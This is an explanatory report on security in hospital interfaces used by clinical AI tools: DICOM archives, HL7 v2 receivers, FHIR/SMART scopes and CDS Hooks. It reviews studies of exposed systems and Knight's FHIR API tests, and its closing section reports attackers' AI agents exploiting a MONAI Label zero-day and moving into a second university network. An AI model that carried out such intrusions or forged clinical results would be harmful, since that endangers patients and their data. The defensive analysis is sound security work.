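The two standards expose a hospital to different kinds of harm. A DICOM archive can be searched, so an intruder may be able to read a great deal. HL7 v2 mainly sends new information to other systems, and most receivers don't support queries.

In the test by Brüggemann and colleagues, only 30 of the 917 systems appeared to process the search. Even those might disclose little to someone who doesn't already know the patient, because HL7 queries don't allow wildcards. One system replied that the query was too vague and requested details such as a phone number, date of birth or full name.

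A stranger who connects to an HL7 v2 receiver can therefore usually read little data but may be able to change a lot of it. A false message could report a wrong potassium level, attach a result to the wrong patient or move a scan down the reading queue. Eavesdropping on the traffic between two systems is a separate threat to privacy, because unencrypted messages contain names and results in readable text. A hospital that ranks its connections only by how many records they could leak might put HL7 v2 near the bottom, even though a forged message could affect treatment within minutes.

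DICOM also carries risks to integrity. Yazdanmehr warns that an attacker could use C-STORE to add images to an existing series, ruining it or introducing false signs of illness. The attacker would need the identifiers that tie an image to a patient's examination, but an AI tool receives these with every scan, so anyone who takes over the tool has them.

Yazdanmehr suggests that archives refuse new images for an existing series after a set time, such as an hour. AI tools could still file their results as a new series, as many already do. The archive could also limit the types of file it accepts from each sender. Orthanc's documentation recommends a filter that restricts which systems may store images and what kinds the server accepts. If the filter let the pulmonary-embolism tool store only structured reports and marked images, an intruder couldn't use the tool to add a fake slice to the original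 CT, but could still use it to file a false report.

### Where the pulmonary-embolism tool is exposed

The tool is a client when it sends results to other systems and a server when other systems send it scans. A hospital has to decide whom to trust for each kind of connection.

**The archive lets the tool search everything.** Sites often allow this because a tool that can search needs no routing rules and can find earlier scans by itself. But it exposes every patient's scans, and an intruder who takes over the tool can also disrupt the archive. Orthanc's documentation warns that a malicious user could make a server with a large database unresponsive by running many searches, and suggests a limit of about 100 results per search. Instead, the router or the archive can send the tool what it needs, including any earlier scans.

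A diagnostic AI tool that accepts images from any sender poses a risk that hospitals may overlook because they think of the archive as the system to protect. An intruder could send the tool a healthy stranger's chest CT labelled with the details of a patient who has a clot. The tool would analyse the scan correctly, find no clot and return a negative result for the patient who has one. The result would come from the real tool at its usual address, so even a strict identity check at the archive would let it through. An intruder could also send so many scans that the tool falls behind on real ones, or send a malformed file that exploits a flaw in its software. Yazdanmehr describes DICOM services as highly prone to such flaws because the standard is so complex.

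**The archive accepts results from anyone who uses the tool's name**, so an intruder can forge a finding without breaking into the tool. The forged result appears in the radiologist's viewer beside the real scan, but the tool's own log has no record of it. The hospital may notice the forgery if it compares the archive's log with the tool's, but few people are likely to do this unless something has already gone wrong.

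The same weakness affects the reading priority, which is sent in HL7 v2 messages. A receiver that trusts the sender field will move a scan up or down the queue for any system that fills in the right sender name, patient and accession number. Different people often manage the two interfaces, so the archive may be well protected while the worklist is still open to forgery.

### What gets lost at a router or interface engine

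At Mayo Clinic in Florida, the AI tool's results reach other systems through the DICOM router and, for reading priorities, the interface engine. Each receiving system communicates only with the last machine in the chain.

The DICOM calling title identifies the system that opened the association, which here is the router. DICOM has a field for the original requester, but it is optional and applies only when a C-MOVE request caused the transfer. A result that the tool sends without such a request therefore arrives under the router's title, without this field to identify the tool.

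An interface engine creates a similar problem in HL7 v2. It may keep the tool's name in the sender field or replace it with the engine's own. If it keeps the tool's name, the receiver still cannot confirm it and has to rely on the engine.

The loss of identity affects permissions as well as logs. Suppose a hospital runs a fracture tool, a lung-nodule tool and the pulmonary-embolism tool behind one router. To the archive, all three are a single sender, so it has to give that sender every permission any of them needs. If the lung-nodule tool must search for old scans through the router, the archive can't distinguish its searches from those of the other two. If one tool starts producing bad results, the archive can't block it without blocking all three, so the hospital has to stop it at the router.

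Routers and engines also concentrate risk because they hold many connections. An engine may pass on admissions from the wards, results from the laboratory and orders from the EHR. The receiving systems are set up to receive all of these from the engine's address, so an intruder who controls the engine can forge any of them. Eichelberg and colleagues raise a related concern about storage shared between hospital systems. Malware on one system with unlimited write access to that storage can damage the image archive and disrupt several other systems at once.

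Hospitals still have good reasons to use a router instead of connecting every AI tool directly to the archive. A dozen direct connections would be harder to configure correctly than one, and many archives would still identify each tool only by its AE title. The router is also the best place to check a result. Because it sends the scans to the tools, it could reject a finding for a scan that the tool never received. It could also record the tool's identity before forwarding the file. But the hospital would have to set up these checks and protect the router at least as carefully as the archive.

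### Is it enough to separate the network?

Hospitals usually address much of this problem with network segmentation, which divides the network into zones and restricts traffic between them. If outsiders can't reach the archive or the interface engine, it matters less that these systems accept whatever name they receive.

Network segmentation works well against outsiders. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, contrast it with "flat" networks, in which devices can communicate with one another with very few controls. They write that correct segmentation significantly reduces the risk of an attack spreading across an organisation. A virus on an office computer, for example, can't easily reach a scanner in another zone. Brüggemann and colleagues attribute most leaks from exposed DICOM and HL7 systems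 to segmentation errors, which suggests that correct segmentation would have prevented them. But their findings also show that when segmentation is the only barrier, one mistake in a firewall's settings may leave the archive open to strangers.

An AI tool can't do its job unless the firewall lets it communicate with the router or the archive. DICOM searches, retrievals and storage requests can all use the same connection, so an ordinary firewall rule that lets the tool store results also lets it try to search. If the model runs in the cloud, the hospital's safety also depends partly on the vendor's security.

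Yazdanmehr advises hospitals to create a separate zone for DICOM, which only imaging devices may reach by the DICOM protocol, while people view images through a web interface with a proper login. An AI tool is neither an imaging device nor a person, so it fits awkwardly into these zones. The simplest solution is to let it in alongside the scanners, where it may be trusted as much as they are.

Eichelberg and colleagues describe a stricter form of segmentation that deals with some of this. In micro-segmentation, software rules allow particular devices to communicate only with one another. A hospital could let the pulmonary-embolism tool exchange data only with the router. An intruder who took over the tool would then see the scans that arrived but couldn't connect to the archive or attack a scanner directly. For a tool with one fixed job, this removes most of the danger of an archive-wide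 leak, provided the router doesn't forward searches to the archive.

Eichelberg and colleagues note that a data diode, a device that physically allows traffic in only one direction, can't work with the DICOM network protocol, because DICOM needs traffic in both directions. Even a tool that only stores results has to wait for the archive to accept the association and confirm each file. To let a tool write to the archive but not read from it, the hospital has to enforce the restriction in software.

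The DICOM organisation doesn't treat the network boundary as sufficient either. DICOM's *Security* page advises hospitals to consider threats from insiders and the benefits of "zero trust", an approach that treats machines inside the network as possibly compromised. A draft of NIST's practice guide on image archives combines micro-segmentation, which limits the machines an intruder can reach, with certificates that let imaging devices and clinical systems prove their identity. The certificates make it harder for one machine to pose as another.

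Neither control can detect a false finding from the real tool. If an intruder takes over the pulmonary-embolism tool and makes it report "no clot", the message still comes from the right machine, with a valid certificate, over a connection the hospital has approved.

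## What can FHIR authorization restrict, and what can it not?

A FHIR server can restrict access much more precisely than a DICOM archive, which can usually do little more than allow or block a tool's searches. For example, a FHIR server can give a program one patient's laboratory results for five minutes and refuse it everything else. But this precision depends on how the hospital sets up the server, and the server can't restrict how records are used after they leave it.

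### How an app gets access

Suppose the emergency doctor isn't yet sure that the patient needs a chest CT. The hospital has another fictional tool, an app that estimates the risk of a clot from blood tests and vital signs, and the doctor opens it from inside the patient's record. The current version of SMART on FHIR, 2.2.0, builds on OAuth 2.0, so the launch follows OAuth's usual steps:

1. The EHR opens the app's web page. It passes along the address of the FHIR server and a launch value, a string of characters that identifies the doctor's current session.
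2. The app reads a settings file on the FHIR server to find the authorization server, the software that issues tokens. HL7 requires every FHIR server that uses authorization to publish this file.
3. The app sends the doctor's browser to the authorization server with the launch value and a list of the scopes it wants.
4. The authorization server identifies the doctor, usually from the existing login, and decides which scopes to grant. It may ask the doctor to approve them.
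5. The browser returns to the app with a short-lived code, which the app exchanges for an access token. With the token come the granted scopes and the context of the launch, such as the patient's identifier.
6. The app requests records from the FHIR server and presents the token each time. The server checks the token, then returns the records or refuses.

The server may grant an app different scopes from the ones it requested. In HL7's example, an app requests read and write access to a patient's allergies, and the server might grant read access only, no access, or access to the patient's entire record. HL7 advises developers to check which scopes the server granted, mainly so that the app doesn't fail by requesting data it isn't allowed to access. An app with too much access still works, so people may not notice the excess.

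The launch context determines which patient the app can see. If the doctor opens the app from the record of patient 123, its patient-level scopes cover only that patient. The context can also include the imaging study open on the screen, which would help an AI tool find the right scan. But HL7 ties these scopes only to the patient, so a tool opened on today's chest CT may be able to look up the patient's other studies. The images themselves usually stay in the PACS, which has its own access controls.

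An app needs the scopes `openid` and `fhirUser` to learn who the doctor is, which matters if the tool has to record whom it acted for. The `offline_access` scope lets an app keep obtaining new tokens after the doctor has logged out. The clot-risk app doesn't need offline access because it gives its answer while the doctor is looking at the screen.

### How to read a scope

A scope for clinical data is a short piece of text with three parts and an optional fourth.

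| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | `patient/` | Records of the one patient in the launch context |
| | `user/` | Records that the current user may access |
| | `system/` | Records that the hospital lets the program itself access, without a user |
| Record type | `Observation` | Laboratory results, vital signs and other measurements |
| | `*` | Every type of record on the server |
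| Letters | `c`, `r`, `u`, `d`, `s` | Create, read, update, delete, search |
| Search limit (optional) | `?category=laboratory` | Only records that match the search |

The scope `user/*.cruds` is broad. The prefix covers every record the current user may access, the asterisk covers every type of record, and the letters let the app create, read, update, delete and search. If a senior doctor opens an app with this scope, the app may be able to read and change most of the hospital's records.

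A narrow scope is `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`. It lets the app read and search the laboratory results of one patient. It doesn't cover vital signs, although FHIR stores those as observations too, and it doesn't let the app change anything. (HL7's full version also gives the address of the code list that defines "laboratory".)

Even the narrow scope covers every laboratory result in the patient's record, which might include an HIV test from ten years ago. A search limit on test type could exclude that result. But a model that uses twenty tests would need a long list of codes, and HL7 warns that long scopes may not fit everywhere software has to send them. A scope could instead refer to a list of codes stored elsewhere, but HL7 still treats that feature as experimental.

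Reading, searching and writing have separate permission letters. With `r` alone, a program can open a record if it already has the record's identifier, but it can't search for others. Write access doesn't include read access, so a hospital could let a tool file results without letting it see other data. A permission may still be broader than the task requires. HL7 points out that an app given `patient/Observation.c` to add blood pressure readings can also add any other kind of observation.

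The letters also have to appear in a fixed order. HL7 made this rule to prevent confusion with other conventions. Without it, a server might take the older scope ending `.read` to mean `r` and `d`, and let the program delete records.

### How a CDS Hooks call works

If the doctor signs the order for the CT, the EHR can call a decision-support service, such as one that checks the patient's kidney function because the contrast dye can be a risk when the kidneys work poorly. Under CDS Hooks 2.0.1, the current version, the service has long since published the hooks it responds to, which are points in the clinician's work such as `order-sign`, and the data it wants for each. The hospital has also vetted the service and agreed with its vendor on which data to provide. If the service will receive prefetched data or a token, the hospital has registered it with the authorization server as well.

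When the doctor signs the order, the EHR sends the service a message that contains:

- the name of the hook and a unique identifier for this call;
- the context, such as the identifiers of the doctor and patient and the draft order;
- prefetched data, if the EHR has looked up any of the records that the service wants;
- optionally, a field called `fhirAuthorization`, which holds an access token, its scopes, its lifetime and the service's own identifier.

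Prefetch can be more precise than a scope. The service supplies a query template, and the EHR fills in the patient's identifier and runs the query. In one of HL7's examples, the query requests only the most recent result of a single blood test. A scope for that test would normally cover all the patient's earlier results as well. The EHR must also prevent each service from seeing the data another service requested. A service that can't get the data it needs must return an error instead of advice.

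The service replies with cards. Each card has a summary of fewer than 140 characters, a source and a level of urgency (info, warning or critical), and may also contain links and suggestions. A suggestion can be to create, update or delete a record. The EHR makes the change once the doctor accepts it, so the service can propose changes without write access.

This arrangement suits AI tools well, but the doctor sometimes has little or no chance to review what the tool does. A suggested update contains the complete new version of a record, while the doctor may see only a short description of the change. A service can also mark a link so that the EHR opens it immediately, and the doctor may then never see the card. If the hospital allows system actions, the EHR can apply a change without the doctor's approval.

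The EHR and the service verify each other in different ways. The EHR starts every exchange, so it can check the service's TLS certificate, as a web browser does. HL7 also recommends that the EHR keep a list of vetted services. To identify itself, the EHR can attach a signed statement to each call, giving the sender, the exact service being called and an expiry time. The service checks the signature with the EHR's public key. The service could check a certificate from the EHR instead, but HL7 considers this impractical for many organisations.

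HL7 requires statements to be signed and forbids signatures based on a shared secret. It recommends, but does not mandate, that services require a statement, and only for calls that could expose sensitive data to the caller.

HL7 recommends that the EHR revoke the token once a call is complete. An intruder who later found the token in the service's log could then not use it. Even if the token works for only a few seconds, the service can keep the data it obtained in that time.

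None of these checks can stop a genuine service from giving dangerous advice. HL7 lists this as a risk and relies mainly on hospitals to vet vendors and agree on terms with them.

### How hospitals lose the precision

Some FHIR servers have no authorization. FHIR defines how programs request records, but SMART, which covers authorization, is a separate standard, and HL7 lets each server's operator decide when a program needs a token. A developer can therefore run a working FHIR server without access control, which is convenient for testing with invented patients. If someone then loads real records for an AI pilot project and forgets to add access control, anyone who can reach the server over the network can read those records and perhaps change them.

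Wildcard scopes are a less obvious problem because the asterisk covers every type of record on the server, including any that the hospital adds later. In HL7's example, a patient approves an app when the server holds only basic patient details. The server later gains genetic data, and the app gets access to it without the patient approving it again. Similarly, an AI tool that a hospital approved two years ago may now be able to read records that nobody considered at the time.

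Older scopes also combine different write permissions. Version 1 of SMART had `.read` and `.write`, and under version 2 a server treats `.write` as permission to create, update and delete. A tool that only needs to add its findings could therefore also overwrite or delete a doctor's. Version 2 lets the hospital grant `c` (create) alone, but developers can still request too much out of habit. Even HL7's examples include `patient/*.cruds` for reading all available data about a patient, although `patient/*.rs` (read and search) would be enough.

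A background service, such as an AI tool that looks for early signs of sepsis, runs without a doctor launching it, so the hospital approves its access in advance. When the tool runs, it proves its identity with a signed request and receives a token that should expire within five minutes.

The short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It offers little protection if an intruder takes over the tool, because the tool can request new tokens for as long as the hospital leaves it registered. With `system/Observation.rs`, each of these tokens covers the observations of every patient, unless the hospital has set a narrower policy on the server. HL7 allows background services to use patient-level scopes, but SMART doesn't supply a way to tell the server which patient each token is for, so the hospital and vendor need their own.

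Narrow tokens offer less protection when tools share a service account. If the sepsis tool shares its account with a tool that updates prescriptions, an intruder could make the sepsis tool request write access to prescriptions, and the authorization server would grant it, even if the tool normally requests only `system/Observation.rs`.

### Servers that check the token but not the record

For each request, a server must check that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the requested record. HL7 requires both checks for background services but leaves the method to the server's developers. If they leave out the second check, any valid token gives access to every record, however narrow its scopes are.

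The security researcher Alissa Knight found this flaw in several systems, as reported in *Playing with FHIR* (Knight, 2021). Between March and September 2021, Knight tested five FHIR APIs, the interfaces through which programs reach a FHIR server. Two belonged to EHR vendors, one to an app developer, and two to aggregators, which collect records from many healthcare providers and make them available to apps. Together, the five APIs supported 48 apps, 38 of which depended on a single company.

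Knight logged in with an ordinary patient or clinician account, recorded the requests that each app sent, and changed details in them to see whether the server would refuse. Knight found no flaws in the two EHR vendors' systems. The other three failed to check whether the user was entitled to the record. With a patient's login, Knight could reach more than 4 million patient and clinician records.

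In one case, the server sent every record in its database and relied on the app to show only the user's own. A medication app let Knight change the doses in other patients' prescriptions. One aggregator did not separate different healthcare providers' data, so a login for one provider's app gave access to the data of another provider's patients.

A company that sells API protection paid for the study, and Knight didn't name the companies tested, so outsiders can't check the findings. Three of the five failed, but a sample that small is weak evidence of how common the flaw is. Still, the results are specific, and HL7 (2021), which develops the standard, encouraged everyone to read the report. It stressed that the flaws were in apps and aggregators, not in the standard or the EHRs tested. Knight added the word "implementations" to the subtitle to make this clearer.

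HL7's defence is correct, but it offers little reassurance to a hospital that sends data to an AI vendor. A vendor that copies records to its own servers is in much the same position as Knight's aggregators. The hospital's server may check every request properly while the vendor's server gives the copies to anyone with a login. In *Feb report on health app vulnerabilities* (Mandel and Downing, 2021), a discussion of Knight's earlier work on health apps, Josh Mandel wrote that the server is responsible for ensuring that a program sees only what it is authorized to see. For copied records, this responsibility falls on the vendor's server.

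### What has changed since 2021

Hospitals can now grant narrower access than they could when Knight did the tests. The US government's adoption of SMART 1.0.0 expired on 1 January 2026, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. That leaves version 2.0.0, with its separate letters and search limits, as the adopted standard. Oracle, which owns the records company Cerner, announced support for version 2.0.0 in January 2025 (Hong, 2025, *Support for new SMART App Launch v2.0.0 features*). InterSystems, which makes a FHIR server, added support in its 2026.1 release. According to Frankel's *2026.1 FHIR Highlight*, that server can reject a request that doesn't match the scopes, or remove the records they don't cover from its response.

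Oracle kept already registered apps on version 1 scopes, and developers have to register again to use the new ones. An AI tool that a hospital connected in 2023 may therefore still have the old combined permission to create, update and delete, even though the server now supports separate permissions for each.

The launch has also become stricter in places. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Blue Button, which gives apps access to Medicare claims data with the patient's approval. CMS's *Coming Soon* (2025) announced that two optional safeguards would become mandatory that December. One, called PKCE, ensures that only the app that started a launch can exchange the code for a token. The other, a value called "state", lets the app confirm that a response belongs to a launch it started.

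These changes affect what access a server can grant and how safely a token reaches the app. Knight's main finding was about servers that ignored the limits on a user's access, and more detailed scopes don't help there. A hospital can only find out whether its server enforces those limits by testing it, for example by using a token for one patient to request another patient's record.

### What a scope leaves out

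Even a server that enforces every scope correctly controls only which records a program may read or change. It does not control several other things that matter a great deal for AI.

SMART scopes cannot restrict the purpose for which a tool uses data. A tool that reads blood results to diagnose sepsis needs the same scope as one that reads them to choose patients for a drug trial. SMART's `intent` launch parameter tells an app which screen to open, but does not limit what the app does with the data.

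**Retention and onward transfer.** A scope can't stop a tool from keeping records or passing them on. The hospital can't detect this from its log either, because the log looks the same whether the tool analyses a note on its own computer or sends it to a model provider abroad.

FHIR authorization cannot restrict which version of a model a program runs. The hospital registers the program, and the vendor can replace the model inside it without changing the program's identity. The new version has the same access the hospital granted to the old one, even if it makes different mistakes.

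Permission to create observations in FHIR covers both preliminary and final findings. An observation's status field can mark it as preliminary, and a server could in principle use a search limit to allow only preliminary ones. But HL7's example of a search limit concerns reading, so a hospital would have to confirm that its server also applies such limits to new records. Otherwise, the tool could mark its own findings as final.

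For now, hospitals mostly handle these matters through contracts and their own software. HL7 is working on two standards that would cover some of them.

### The Permission resource

The first is Permission, a FHIR record type in which a hospital could write its access rules in a form that software can read. HL7's *Data Access Policies* defines its contents. A rule can name who may act, including a device as well as a person or organisation. It can also specify the data, the permitted actions, the purpose and when the permission is valid. It can list parts of the record that the server must remove, and things the recipient must or must not do with the rest.

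A hospital could use this to state, for instance, that the sepsis tool may read laboratory results for treatment until the end of the year. It could also have software refuse everything the rules don't expressly allow. If the hospital kept a separate device record for each version of the model, it could perhaps limit the permission to one version.

A rule about purpose or retention would still depend on the recipient's cooperation. The hospital's server can withhold data from a tool whose declared purpose isn't allowed, but it can't check whether the declaration is true or whether the vendor later deletes its copy. A written rule would help, though, because the vendor's software could read and apply it automatically, and an auditor could see what the vendor had agreed to.

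Permission is a long way from routine use. Release 6 of FHIR (R6) is meant to rule out later changes that would break existing software, so HL7 moved immature record types out of the core standard before the first full R6 ballot. Health Samurai's *The Problem R6 Had to Solve* lists Permission among about 27 that moved, and warns that software makers may overlook it there. They might instead use FHIR's record type for patient consent for rules unrelated to consent.

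The guide that now contains Permission is still a draft. HL7 rates it at maturity level 1, close to the bottom of its scale, and has temporarily disabled the guide's examples because one of its tools can't process them. R6 isn't finished either. According to HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*, there will be at least one more ballot, and release 5 remains the current version.

### AI Transparency on FHIR

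The other project, HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, sets out how a record can show that AI helped to produce or change it. The simplest method is a security label, AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which can apply to a whole record or to one part, such as the conclusion of a report. The label doesn't identify the model or show whether a doctor has checked the result.

Those details go into a linked record called Provenance. HL7 says this record can contain the model's name, version and maker, the prompt, the patient data the model received, and the person who reviewed the output. If a hospital later discovers that one version of a model was faulty, it can search for the findings that version produced. The hospital can't do this if the log shows only which service account wrote them.

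The developers disagreed at first about whether every record needs the label. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), an account of a meeting that August, reports that the draft let software use either the label or the Provenance record. John Moehrke, who worked on the guide, had come to favour a compulsory label, because without one a program has to look for a Provenance record every time it checks whether AI was involved. HL7's change log now lists the label as always required.

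Health Samurai reports that Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, already uses the guide in two medical practices with about ten doctors. Software there turns speech into text and replaces identifying details before a language model proposes entries for the record. A doctor approves each entry before the system saves it with its Provenance record. Sussdorff was also adding an "AI assisted" label to the affected fields, and a doctor can click the label to see the details.

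In this example, the speech software and the language model can each introduce errors, but HL7's guide doesn't explain how to record a chain of models. Sussdorff's team does this by saving the transcript as a separate record with its own Provenance.

As of late November 2026, the guide was close to publication but apparently still unpublished. HL7 had labelled the latest text version 1.0.0, but it still carried a notice that it was not an authorized publication. HL7's *StandUps* (2026), a feed of newly published standards, had no entry for the guide between early September and late October.

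Even when it is final, the guide won't restrict what an AI tool may do. The system that writes a record also declares whether AI was involved, and HL7 has left detecting undeclared AI out of the guide's scope. But permission rules can select records by their security labels, so a hospital could, for example, stop an automated ordering system from reading AI-labelled findings.

The guide covers only FHIR records, and HL7 has left HL7 v2 for possible future work. The pulmonary-embolism tool returns its findings as DICOM files and moves scans up the queue with an HL7 v2 message, so neither would carry the new label unless the hospital also converted the result to FHIR.

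## How often are clinical interfaces left open, and what has followed?

Unlike the servers that Knight broke into, some clinical systems require no login, and some of these accept connections from anywhere on the internet. Two groups of researchers published counts of such systems in July 2026.

Both groups measured exposure, meaning that a stranger can connect to a system. A flaw is a mistake in software or its settings that gives people access they shouldn't have, and an incident happens only when someone uses that access. An archive can be exposed for years without an incident, and an intruder already inside a hospital can exploit a flaw in an archive that no outsider can reach.

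### Testing an archive without reading it

In October 2025, Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet from a single server in Germany for machines that accepted connections on any of 31 ports that medical software commonly uses. About 225 million responded. Most had nothing to do with medicine, so the researchers sent each one a message in DICOM, HL7 v2 or FHIR and kept only those that replied in the same protocol.

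The researchers then tested whether the systems would disclose records, without reading any. With DICOM, they connected under an arbitrary AE title, requested the first patient on file and looked only at the status code in the reply. FHIR can count matching records without sending them, so they requested a count of the patients on each server. With HL7 v2, they relied on their search for a fictional patient, "Mr Spock".

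| Protocol | Endpoints found | Result of the test | Share supporting encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICOM | 9,141 | 1,780 returned patient data | 4.6% |
| HL7 v2 | 917 | 30 appeared to process the search | 0.2% |
| FHIR | 1,477 | 242 disclosed a patient count, about 2.1 million in total | 33.4% |

An endpoint is an address where a service responds, and one machine can have several. Across all three protocols, 94.4% of the exposed systems did not support encryption.

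The DICOM result is the most reliable of the three. Of the 1,903 endpoints that accepted a search connection, 93.5% returned patient data without any further check.

Brüggemann and colleagues describe 903 HL7 v2 systems as having no authentication, since none showed any sign of UAC. Another 14 seemed to check the sender's name. But 677 systems replied that they couldn't process the search, and another 181 sent replies that were empty or too unclear to classify. Most of the 903 would probably accept a false laboratory result from a stranger, which endangers patients but doesn't prove that their data leaked.

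The researchers report 2,841 services with authentication flaws, but their figures for the three protocols add up to 2,925. Both totals combine archives that disclosed patient data with HL7 v2 receivers that mostly couldn't disclose it, so the figures for each protocol are more informative.

### Whose 2.1 million patients?

The FHIR figure needs the most caution. Three servers account for 80% of the 2.1 million patients, and Brüggemann and colleagues acknowledge that the total may include duplicates and test data. They searched 13 standard web paths, some taken from lists of public test servers. Hospitals can choose any path, so this method may find demonstration systems more easily than working ones. The number of open endpoints is also slightly uncertain, because the researchers report 242 but say that only 225 answered the request for patient data.

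They also tested FHIR servers from Lantern, a project that collects the addresses that US developers of health record software publish. Of the 51,443 endpoints they could reach, only one disclosed patient data, and it held data on a single patient.

An AI app that connects to a major vendor's EHR probably uses this well-protected kind of server. The open servers are more likely to have been set up separately, perhaps for a test or pilot project, and a small AI project could easily create another open one.

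### A count without the decoys

Some systems that respond to a scan are honeypots, decoys that imitate a real system to record what intruders do. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, tried to exclude them from their count. In January 2026 they scanned five ports that DICOM software commonly uses and found 6,646 machines that responded in DICOM. They discarded 2,625 (39%) as honeypots or other false positives.

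Two rules accounted for most of the exclusions. One removed 1,419 machines that offered DICOM on more than three of the five ports, which a real archive has little reason to do. The other removed 1,194 that left out an identifier the standard requires. Of the remaining 4,021 machines, 42 refused the connection and 3,979 accepted it without credentials.

That is more than twice the 1,780 leaking services in the other study, even though Yaben and colleagues removed decoys and Brüggemann and colleagues didn't. The two figures measure different things. Yaben's group stopped at C-ECHO, the command that tests a connection, to avoid touching patient data. An archive that accepts C-ECHO from a stranger may also accept a search, but the group didn't check.

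| Measure | Brüggemann and colleagues, October 2025 | Yaben and colleagues, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responded in DICOM | 9,141 endpoints on 8,169 machines | 6,646 machines |
| Discarded as decoys or noise | None | 2,625 machines |
| Answered the connection test | 4,500 endpoints | 3,979 machines |
| Returned patient data | 1,780 endpoints | Not tested |

The connection test figures are the closest match and are fairly similar, but they aren't fully comparable. Yaben's group tried up to five AE titles when a server rejected the first, while the other group refused on ethical grounds to guess titles.

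Decoys probably inflate the 1,780 as well. Yaben's group ran a honeypot that returned all 50 of its invented patients to anyone who searched for them, and Brüggemann's test would have recorded it as a leak. Subtracting 39% from the 1,780 would be wrong, though, because decoys may be more or less likely than real archives to answer a search. The filter can also mistake other software for a honeypot, since Yaben and colleagues concede that such software could leave out the identifier. It can miss honeypots too. While notifying vendors, the group learned of 147 that imitated OsiriX, a program for viewing scans.

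The owners of the real systems are also hard to identify. Yaben's group could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics. The group still rejects the idea that open archives hold only test data, citing Yazdanmehr's 2023 scan, which found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 open servers. That scan is good evidence that many open archives held real patients' data at the time, but it can't show what the systems found in 2026 contain.

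### Who connects to an open archive?

Brüggemann and colleagues ran a honeypot in Germany that imitated DICOM, HL7 v2 and FHIR for nine months, until August 2025. It received 3,425 DICOM requests, of which about 12% were searches. Some came from well-known services that index internet-connected devices, and others from addresses the researchers couldn't attribute. There were no HL7 v2 or FHIR requests. Attackers may therefore not yet be scanning for those two protocols on a large scale, but a single honeypot can't rule out targeted attacks elsewhere.

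Yaben and colleagues ran two DICOM decoys for 324 days and logged 23,405 sessions, of which 4,998 remained after they removed traffic that wasn't DICOM. Much of the excess on one decoy came from their own university's network scanner. *DICOMHawk* (2026) describes a newer decoy that avoids this problem by recording a session only after it receives a valid DICOM request.

The remaining sessions included 15 searches from three sources, each covering all patients in the archive. All 15 succeeded. Twelve came from an academic institution that says on its website that it carries out only non-malicious scans. A real archive would still have sent that institution its patients' details.

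Most of the 131 addresses that sent a C-ECHO went no further. Yaben and colleagues suggest that skilled attackers recognised the decoy and lost interest. This is possible, since one of the device search engines had correctly labelled both machines as honeypots. A simpler explanation is that many of these visitors were only counting servers; Yaben's own scanner also stops after C-ECHO.

### What changed after the warnings

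Brüggemann and colleagues first reported their findings to a national computer emergency team, which replied that it wasn't responsible for notifying the owners. They then sent warnings about 5,806 machines to 550 email addresses, mostly addresses that network operators provide for reporting abuse. Many of these belong to internet or hosting companies, which would have had to pass the warning on to a clinic.

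Four weeks later, the researchers repeated the scans. About 3,000 DICOM machines had disappeared, but 2,854 new ones had appeared, many of them perhaps the same machines at new addresses. The net reduction was 1.6% for DICOM, 3.7% for HL7 v2 and 15.1% for FHIR. Only 26 people answered the questionnaire that came with the warning. Nearly all said they had exposed their system on purpose, and 13 added that it was a honeypot.

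The follow-up by Yaben and colleagues shows how easily researchers can mistake ordinary turnover for repair. Around half of the services they had reached in January were gone by April, before they had warned anyone. After the warnings, fewer than 5% of the changes they saw made a system meaningfully safer. Most vendors were resistant or sceptical, and some blamed their customers for configuring the software badly.

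Earlier warnings had not solved the problem either. According to Brüggemann and colleagues, a 2016 study found 719 completely unprotected DICOM systems. In 2019, the security company Greenbone found open archives containing 24.3 million examinations. Sixty days later it found 35 million, even though 11 countries had taken all their open systems offline. HC3's *Picture Archiving Communication Systems (PACS) Vulnerability* (2020), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, warned hospitals that anyone could find vulnerable archives with simple, freely available tools. In June 2021, the department itself issued another alert (HHS, 2021), which added that an intruder could spread malicious code from an imaging system to other parts of the network.

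Old software adds to the risk. Brüggemann and colleagues found 1,373 exposed systems running versions with known security flaws, and Yaben and colleagues found 1,551 with flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. Both groups inferred this from version numbers and did not test whether the flaws could be exploited. One flaw in an old version of DCMTK, the widely used DICOM library, had been public since 2022, and Yaben's group saw no sign that owners were updating the affected systems.

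### Are any of these systems AI tools?

Both studies measured only internet-facing interfaces of the kind AI tools use, and neither counted the tools themselves. A scan can often identify the DICOM software that responds, but it can't show whether a diagnostic model is running behind it. Yaben and colleagues found 1,069 systems built on open-source libraries that they couldn't match to a product, and some of these could be AI servers.

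Most AI tools that a hospital has properly installed are behind its firewall, where outside scans can't detect them. A smaller test by Yaben's group is more informative about conditions there. The group installed four image archives and two viewers from five vendors and examined their default settings. None of the six products required a login for DICOM connections or encrypted the traffic, and only one checked AE titles and network addresses by default. In every product, a program that completed the opening exchange could use all the DICOM services.

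The researchers had to turn off the Windows firewall to run the test, so the defaults alone don't expose a system to the internet. But inside a hospital, the firewall has to let an AI tool through to the archive. If nobody has changed the defaults, the tool may be able to search, retrieve and store data without restriction. Six products are too few to show how common this is, and a hospital's installer may well tighten the settings.

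### An attack on an AI imaging server

In September 2026, attackers broke into MONAI Label, an open-source server whose AI models help people mark organs and tumours on scans, often to produce training data for other models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software*, reports that the campaign ran from 8 to 10 September and targeted university networks in East Asia.

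The attackers used AI agents for most of the work. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day*, a summary of Amazon's findings, reports that the agents took about 11 minutes to go from mapping the server's interface to writing files on it. They later gained full control of the machine, and the operator then directed them into a second university's network. Amazon could follow the attack because the attackers had left their own agent software on the internet without a password. Amazon linked the attackers to China with moderate confidence.

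MONAI Label does not require a login unless someone turns it on, and its developers say it should not be exposed to the internet. Turning on the login would have kept strangers out, but someone with an ordinary annotator's account could still have exploited the flaw, according to *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), a post by the security company Suriq. Annotators need to upload images and labels, but the server also let them write files far outside the upload folder.

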